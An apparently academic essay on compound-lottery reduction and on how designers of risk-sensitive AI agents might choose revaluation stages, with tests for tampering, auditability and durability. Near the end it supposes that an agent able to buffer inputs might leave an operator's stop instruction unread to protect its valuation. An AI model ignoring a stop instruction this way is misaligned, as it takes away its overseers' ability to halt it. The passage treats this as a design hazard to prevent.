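The defenders' case is stronger if people violate reduction as a matter of taste than if they do so by mistake, because a mistake gives a designer little reason to build the violation into software. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) offered students at the University of British Columbia bets on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns. Each urn held ten balls, all red or black.

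| Urn | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Five red and five black |
| 2 | Unknown |
| 3 | Any number of red balls from 0 to 10, each equally likely |
| 4 | All red or all black, equally likely |

Students picked a colour for each urn and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars in the main experiment, with 104 students, and 20 dollars in a second one, with 38. The chance of winning is one half on urns 1, 3 and 4, so anyone who reduces compound lotteries should name the same price for all three. Only 23 of the 142 students did. Of those 23, 22 also gave urn 2 the same price as urn 1, which shows indifference to the missing information. Of the other 119 students, 6 gave urns 1 and 2 the same price.

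The violations followed two main patterns. One group tended to price urns 1 and 4 alike and urn 3 differently, as Segal's theory predicts, since urns 1 and 4 each resolve in a single stage. Another group of about the same size tended to price urn 1 highest and urn 4 lowest, with urn 3 in between. Halevy suggests that the second pattern may come from a rule of thumb that makes sense when someone draws several balls from the same urn. With two draws, the chance of losing both bets is 0.25 for urn 1, 0.35 for urn 3 and 0.5 for urn 4. Applying the rule to a single draw is an understandable mistake.

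Halevy's measure counts someone as reducing only if three prices are exactly equal, so careless pricing looks like a violation. Its procedure for eliciting prices is itself a lottery, and Halevy acknowledges that it may misstate the values of people who violate reduction.

*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) reports two studies of 209 students, 124 of them from an elite French engineering school, using bets that paid 50 euros. In the study closest to Halevy's, 17 of 115 students reduced compound bets, valuing them the same as simple bets with the same overall probabilities. Eleven of the 75 engineering students did this, as did 6 of the 40 others, so mathematical training made no difference. If violations were just mistakes in multiplying probabilities, the engineering students should have done better.

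The other study, with 94 students, suggests the opposite. For bets with an even chance of winning, the non-engineers valued compound bets at an average of 2.36 euros less than simple ones, while the difference for the engineers was only 0.14 euros. But the engineers' average combines two opposite results. Those who saw the simple bets first valued the compound bets at 1.57 euros less, and those who saw the compound bets first valued them at 1.61 euros more. A settled preference should not reverse with the order of the questions, though with about 25 engineers in each group, neither figure is statistically strong. The timing of resolution mattered little, and when all the risk resolved in the first of two stages, the average value was not significantly different from that of a simple bet.

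According to *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most subjects, both students and policy makers, reduce compound lotteries when the probabilities are simple enough. This suggests that difficulty explains a good part of the violations of reduction, although the regular patterns in Halevy's data are hard to explain by mistakes alone.

*Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries* (Halevy and Ozdenoren, 2022) reports that several groups have replicated the link between reduction and indifference to ambiguity, including in a representative sample of Americans. It also proves that, under axioms connecting the two kinds of gamble, an agent that reduces compound lotteries can't be averse to ambiguity. The link was weaker in Abdellaoui and colleagues' data, where four of the 17 participants who reduced compound lotteries still cared about ambiguity. All four were engineers. Halevy and Ozdenoren note that some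 people may think it is a mistake not to reduce but rational to be averse to ambiguity, and they don't think their result rules out that combination.

Halevy's experiment would be easy to adapt for a language model by asking for its lowest selling price for each urn in a separate conversation. But the model might give equal prices only because it recognised a well-known experiment, or unequal prices because of bad arithmetic. It would be better to also ask the model for the overall chance of winning on each urn, and check whether its prices still differed when it got those chances right.

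A nested agent can calculate the overall chances correctly, but it would still fail Halevy's test because its rule doesn't use them. Evidence that people violate reduction by accident therefore doesn't show that the agent is making an error. It does weaken one reason for building such an agent, which is that its users value gambles the same way and would want it to do so for them.

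## How a designer could fix the stages

Every nested agent has stages, because its program revalues its prospects at some points and not at others. If nobody chose those points, they follow from a frame rate, a tokenizer or the order of two lines of code. A designer who wants a better reason for placing the stages needs a way to compare stagings that doesn't start from the value she wants a particular gamble to have.

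### Five tests

- *Re-description*: the stages stay the same when somebody redraws the tree. Otherwise the agent's prices depend on who does the drawing, which is how the trader in the previous section made his 0.3.
- *Tampering*: outsiders cannot change the stages cheaply. Covering a coin or splitting a message costs almost nothing. If it moves the agent's price, everyone who deals with the agent has a reason to do it.
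- *Audit*: another engineer can recover the stages from the logs. If she can't, she has no way to tell whether the agent followed its rule or rearranged its stages to get a better number.
- *Durability*: the agent's values survive learning, new hardware and a new tokenizer. The designer approved a certain degree of caution, and a faster camera is no reason to change it.
- *Computation*: the agent can work with the stages. To fold back, it has to know them in advance, even on branches it may never reach, and there can't be too many of them.

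These tests and three of the stagings below (the information clock, stages at choices, and declared boundaries) are original proposals, though all of them may have precedents. The rescaled clock and the inference of stages from choices come from published work done for other purposes.

The tests are unnecessary for an entropic agent, because its values are the same under every staging. An agent with a single stage at the end passes all of them except perhaps computation, but this is just policy-level evaluation. The tests matter to a designer who wants a non-entropic rule and more than one valuation.

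### A fixed clock

With a fixed clock, a new stage begins at every tick, and everything that arrives between two ticks counts as one piece of news. The order in which the software checks two sensors then doesn't matter, unless a tick falls between the two checks. Timestamps also make the stages easy to audit.

The designer still has to choose the length of the tick. According to *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), steps in the control tasks of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, range from 0.008 seconds for a hopping robot to 0.05 seconds for a double pendulum. Suppose an agent's penalty for each step is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in that step. With the same steady noise, the total penalty per second would be two and a half times as large for the shorter steps.

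The published remedy is to rescale the one-step rule to the length of the step. In this way, Madan and colleagues obtain a limit that does not depend on any time grid, and a designer can calculate it by nesting the rescaled rule on a fine grid. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* takes a similar approach to ordinary value learning. It gives scalings for several of the algorithm's other settings once the designer knows the rough length of the time step.

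A single scaling factor may not be enough. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn the whole distribution of their returns. As decisions become more frequent, each action lasts less time and makes less difference, so the distributions for different actions become harder to tell apart. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the gap between average returns shrinks in proportion to the step length, while the distance between the distributions can shrink as slowly as its square root. With steps a hundred times shorter, the averages would be a hundred times closer but the distributions might be only ten times closer. Multiplying by a hundred to restore the gap between averages would then leave the rest of the distribution ten times too spread out. Wiltzer and colleagues therefore define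 the *superiority*, which compares an action's distribution of returns with the policy's, and scale it to the decision frequency. In simulated option trading, it produced better controllers at high frequencies. A designer who rescales a nested risk measure faces the same two rates, although the agents in the paper do not nest one.

The two coins show a different weakness. Suppose the agent subtracts from the mean a share w of the gap between the mean and the worst-half average, where w is 1 for one-second ticks and proportional to the square root of the tick length. Suppose also that the coins land 0.6 seconds apart. With one-second ticks, the gamble is worth 0.5 if both coins land within the same tick and 0 if they land in different ticks. With half-second ticks it is worth 0.29, and with ticks of a hundredth of a second it is worth 0.90.

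Rescaling suits uncertainty that resolves gradually, because many small penalties add up. A coin flip resolves all at once and incurs only one small penalty, so the agent approaches indifference to risk as its clock gets faster. The same happens in Madan and colleagues' explicit construction, where the extra weight on a bad outcome is at most a constant times the step length. Their theorem covers jumps that arrive without warning at a steady average rate, so it doesn't apply to a coin flip due at a known moment.

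The fixed clock therefore passes the durability test for steady noise but fails it for scheduled news. It also fails for computations, because a faster processor finishes more of them per tick. Someone could also tamper with the stages, since briefly delaying the second coin may push it past a tick.

### A clock that runs on information

A clock could instead advance with the information the agent receives, starting a new stage whenever a set number of bits has arrived. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so each fair coin carries one bit. If each stage takes two bits, the two coins form one stage and are worth 0.5, whether the agent sees them together or in turn. If each stage takes one bit, the coins are worth 0 when seen in turn. When seen together, they still have to count as one stage, because splitting them would require an order, which would bring back the problem of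 re-description.

This clock still works well when the tokenizer changes. A model produces two bits of text whether it writes H and then T, each with probability one half, or writes HT as one token with probability one quarter. The count no longer depends on the number of tokens, though stages still can't begin in the middle of a token.

However, counting bits fails the tampering test. Suppose the threshold is two bits and somebody sends the agent one irrelevant bit before the coins land. The first coin then completes a stage, the second coin belongs to the next one, and the gamble's value falls from 0.5 to 0.

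A designer can keep irrelevant messages from advancing the clock by measuring how much of the payoff's variance each observation resolves. The total for the two coins has a variance of 0.5, and each coin resolves half of it. This measure also helps with the long proof from the section on computations, where the agent's confidence moved by one percentage point at a time. Each step resolves a variance of 0.0001, so if a stage ends once 0.01 has been resolved, it takes a hundred steps, and one small disappointment no longer triggers a new valuation.

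But how much variance an observation resolves depends on the agent's own forecasts. If a program learns to judge a proof from partial results, it resolves variance earlier and its stages change, so this way of fixing the stages fails the durability test. An auditor would need a log of the forecasts as well as the inputs.

A designer could go further and penalise the variance itself, but the agent would then refuse some gambles that carry no risk of loss. Suppose it values a gamble at its expected payoff minus half the variance that the stages will resolve. The two coins are then worth 0.75 under any staging, because the variances at successive stages always add up to the same total. But a 1 per cent chance of 1,000, with nothing to lose otherwise, has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900, so the agent would value it at −4,940. Beiglböck and colleagues showed, for as few as two periods, that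 a rule that depends only on the final distribution and meets the other conditions must be entropic. This rule is not entropic, so it must violate one of those conditions.

### Stages where the agent can act

Dynamic consistency matters only where the agent has a choice, so a designer might begin a stage only when the agent can act on what it has learned. The agent has no choice to make in the two-coin example, so under this rule the coins are worth 0.5 however they are revealed, and threatening to uncover the first coin no longer earns anything.

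Machines with few decision points are feasible. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* describes policies that adapt how often they make decisions, so that an agent acts only when necessary. These policies are meant to speed up training, and the paper's argument is not about stages.

An outsider can create a stage by making an offer. Suppose a trader lets the agent exchange the gamble for a sure 0.01 after the first coin lands. The agent now has a choice at that point, so it revalues. It would keep the gamble after heads, when it is worth 1, and accept 0.01 after tails, when the gamble is worth 0. The worst half of these outcomes is worth 0.01. An offer the agent was free to ignore has therefore lowered the value of its position from 0.5 to 0.01, and the agent would pay up to 0.49 to prevent it.

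The designer could reply that an option creates a stage only if the best plan uses it. If the agent judges plans in one stage, the best plan here is to ignore the offer, so the offer creates no stage and the value stays at 0.5. But the agent can't identify the best plan until it knows how to value plans, which depends on the stages. And if tails comes up, the agent will ignore the offer only if something binds it to the plan. In its simple form, the proposal fails the tampering test, and repairing it raises computational problems.

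### Declared boundaries

The designer of an agent that works through conversation and tools can declare that stages end at certain events, such as a user's turn or a tool's result. Software already marks these events, so they are easy to audit, and replacing the tokenizer doesn't move them.

If every tool result ends a stage, the company that runs the tool can lower the value of the two-coin gamble from 0.5 to 0 by splitting its message in two. The designer can prevent this by ending the stage only when the agent delivers the finished task, so that all the results before then belong to one stage. The gamble is then worth 0.5 whether or not the company splits the message. Users could still divide one task into several, so tampering remains possible wherever other people control when a stage ends.

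Long stages also make planning harder. The agent has to make choices within a stage, such as which tool to call next, but it can't revalue its prospects when it makes them. It therefore has to rank complete plans for the stage and keep to the best one. With declared boundaries, the agent evaluates whole policies within each stage and folds back between stages. The computation is manageable as long as each stage contains few observations that call for a planned response.

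A declaration can cover only the events its writer thought of. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, Hammond (2026) studies "enlivened" decision trees, which grow in ways nobody can model in advance. He considers them a more severe limitation than a mis-specified model or unforeseen contingencies. An agent that receives a new kind of message, perhaps from another agent in the middle of a task, needs a default for whether the message starts a new stage. Letting the current stage continue seems safer, because then the sender can't create stages.

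### Inferring stages from choices

Economists have instead asked how an observer could discover when a person expects to learn. They use a *menu*, a set of options from which the person will choose later. A person who expects useful news before the choice will value a menu more than any single item on it.

*A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two states of the world. Bet f pays 1 in the first state, bet g pays 1 in the second, and h pays 3/4 in both. Someone who has to commit now prefers h. If she thinks she might learn the true state before choosing, she prefers the menu of all three to h alone. If she is sure she will learn it, removing h from the menu leaves her no worse off.

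The same reasoning could help detect insider trading. An employee who can sell her shares early has a menu of two options, keeping them or taking the market price, while an employee with restricted shares must hold them. An employee without private information should be indifferent between the two kinds of share. If she is reluctant to accept restricted shares, she may expect to know something before the public does.

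Dillenberger and colleagues recover the timing in more detail by giving each menu a date by which the person must choose from it. They also describe how to infer what someone will know by the time she has to choose. The observer picks two states and lets her choose between a single bet that pays in both and a menu of two bets, one paying in each state. A person who will be able to tell the states apart loses nothing by taking the menu, while anyone else prefers the single bet.

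The two coins have four possible results, which make six pairs. Suppose an expected-utility agent must choose after the first toss and before the second. If it will see the coins one at a time, it is indifferent for the four pairs in which the first coin differs and prefers the single bet for the other two. If it will see both coins together at the end, it prefers the single bet for all six.

*Subjective Probability over a Subjective Decision Tree* (Takeoka 2005; journal version 2007) uses menus of menus instead of dates. Two assets pay 100 dollars in opposite states, which someone considers equally likely. She can commit to one asset now, choose between them in period 1, or wait until period 2 to choose.

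| Her ranking | When she expects to learn |
|---|---|
| All three equally good | Never |
| Both delays equally good, and better than committing | Period 1 only |
| Period 2 better than the other two, which are equally good | Period 2 only |
| Period 2 better than period 1, and period 1 better than committing | Both periods |

An ordinary menu can't distinguish the last three cases, because in each of them she would rather keep both assets available than commit to one. Takeoka shows that a full set of such rankings determines the signals a person expects, their timing and their probabilities.

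Both papers assume that larger menus are never worse. This excludes an agent with stages at choices, since the trader's offer of 0.01 made it worse off. Dillenberger and colleagues also assume that waiting to choose is never worse, and that the date makes no difference when there is only one option. Their result about filtrations also requires that the true state determine what the person learns, so for a computing agent, the list of states would have to include the results of unfinished calculations.

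The most important assumption is independence. Dillenberger and colleagues defend it for someone who wants to obey the expected utility axioms, and Takeoka defends it for someone who is sure her later preferences will be linear in probabilities. The theorems therefore recover the stages for agents whose values do not depend on those stages.

Parts of the method still work for some other agents, but not for all. Suppose an agent values options by their worst-half average. Each single bet on one of the two coins wins half the time, so its worst-half average is 0, and the corresponding menus are also worth 0. The agent is therefore indifferent in all six comparisons, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it will know both results before the second toss. The comparisons give the correct partition if the agent instead uses the rule halfway between the mean and the worst-half average, which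 is strictly monotone.

Even then, the agent's preferences show what it expects to know, not where it revalues. A nested agent and a policy-level agent that both expect to see the coins in turn would show the same pattern of preferences. To find the stages, an observer would have to compare the agent's price for the two-coin gamble when the coins appear together with its price when they appear in turn. Prices of 0.5 and 0, respectively, would show that the agent revalues the gamble after the first coin.

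Inferring stages from an agent's choices is a circular way to fix them, because those choices come from a program whose stages somebody has already set. It also fails the durability test, since the inferred stages change whenever the agent's expectations do. It is more useful for checking whether an agent's behaviour matches the stages its designer declared.

### Natural and constructed stages

The tests don't explain why the agent's values should depend on a staging at all. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) discusses a similar question about states of the world. Leonard Savage's axioms lead to expected utility with personal probabilities, and Gilboa and colleagues find the axioms more compelling when the states are given in the problem than when an analyst has constructed them.

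They compare two experiments by Daniel Ellsberg. One uses a single urn of 30 red balls and 60 of two other colours, like the urn in the section on sensor readings. The colours are the states, anyone can check afterwards which colour came up, and the eight possible bets are easy to imagine. The other uses two urns, one with known contents and one with unknown contents, and the subject bets on a colour from one of them. To apply Savage's axioms, an analyst has to define each state as a pair of draws, one from each urn. The subject is offered four bets, but the analysis requires her to rank sixteen. It also relies on the event that the two draws have different colours, which she will never observe because she sees only one draw.

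Elga and Gustafsson's money pump relies on the same type of event, namely whether "heads" and "there is extraterrestrial life" are both true or both false. By this standard the event looks contrived. But a trader who could announce the answer would make it observable, so the objection is weaker in a market than in a laboratory.

Gilboa and colleagues give two marks of a natural state, and both carry over to stages. A natural stage would be part of the problem before anybody applies a decision rule, and the agent could verify afterwards that it had occurred. A user's reply meets both conditions. A token is easy to verify, but it exists only because someone built a tokenizer. The programmer usually chooses the order of the steps within a calculation, and the inconsistent worlds that a designer needs to represent the calculation are as constructed as the states in the two-urn problem.

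People invented exam dates and stock-market hours, but students and investors reasonably treat them as given, because somebody else fixed them for other reasons before the decision arose. A computing agent's stages can be natural in the same way, even though engineers designed its messages and tool calls. In this sense, a staging can be natural for one task and not for another. Trading software may have a natural stage at the close of the market, while a program that proves theorems has none until it delivers a proof.

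If folding back is more compelling at natural stages, a designer has a reason to put stage boundaries there and merge everything in between. A designer could also divide uncertainty by "issue" instead of time, as agents do in *A theory of subjective compound lotteries* (2009). Those agents may prefer one gamble to another with the same probabilities because it depends on a different issue. The designer could treat everything the sensors might report as one issue and everything the agent has yet to compute as another. The two coins would then form one stage, and so would two digits of pi. The designer would still have to order the two stages for a gamble on one coin and one digit.

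### Agents that choose their own stages

An agent that can leave inputs in a buffer can also set the stages itself. If reading the first coin creates a stage, the agent can wait until both coins have landed and read them together. This raises the value of the gamble from 0 to 0.5, but the agent can no longer act on the first coin's result before the second coin lands.

To see when that is worthwhile, suppose the agent can exchange the gamble for a sure amount after the first coin lands. It uses the rule halfway between the mean and the worst-half average. The table compares a nested agent that must read each coin as it lands, a nested agent that can buffer, and an agent that ranks whole policies.

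| Sure amount | Must read in turn | Can buffer | Ranks whole policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

When the sure amount is 0.40, the buffering agent leaves the coin unread and keeps the gamble, as the best policy requires. When the sure amount is 0.70, it reads the coin and takes the sure amount after tails, as the policy-level agent does, although it assigns its position a lower value than that agent does. The two behave differently only when the sure amount is between 0.50 and about 0.58. In that range, the buffering agent refuses free information, as in the previous section's example with 0.55, while the policy-level agent uses it.

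In this example, buffering moves the agent towards policy-level evaluation because it removes stages that serve no purpose, but this is not a general rule. With the coin and the spinner, the worst-half average is 0.75 for a single stage but 1 if the agent reads the coin first. An agent that can choose the reading order will read the coin first and refuse an offer of 0.9, although the policy-level value is 0.75. It drifts towards whichever staging gives the highest value, so a rule that its designer intended to be cautious becomes less cautious as the agent gets better at arranging its inputs.

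Self-staging fails the audit test unless the logs record when each input arrived as well as when the agent read it. It can also be dangerous, because an operator's instruction to stop is an input, and an agent allowed to leave inputs unread to protect its valuation might leave that one unread.

A complete ban would be hard to enforce. The agent could ask a tool to return both results in one message, which is often done for efficiency, or it could reorder its calculations. A designer can more easily remove the incentive by making the stages independent of when the agent reads anything. If the stage ends with the task, the two coins are worth 0.5 whether or not the agent looks at the first one, so it gains nothing by not looking. It can also use what it sees. If it can exchange the coins for a sure amount of 0.55, and it ranks whole policies within the stage, it would read the first coin, take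 the exchange after tails, and value its position at 0.79.

Buffering would still be reasonable for practical purposes, such as saving computation, as long as urgent messages bypass the buffer. If a designer finds her agent delaying inputs for no such purpose, she has probably included a stage in which nothing useful happens, and she can merge it with the next one.
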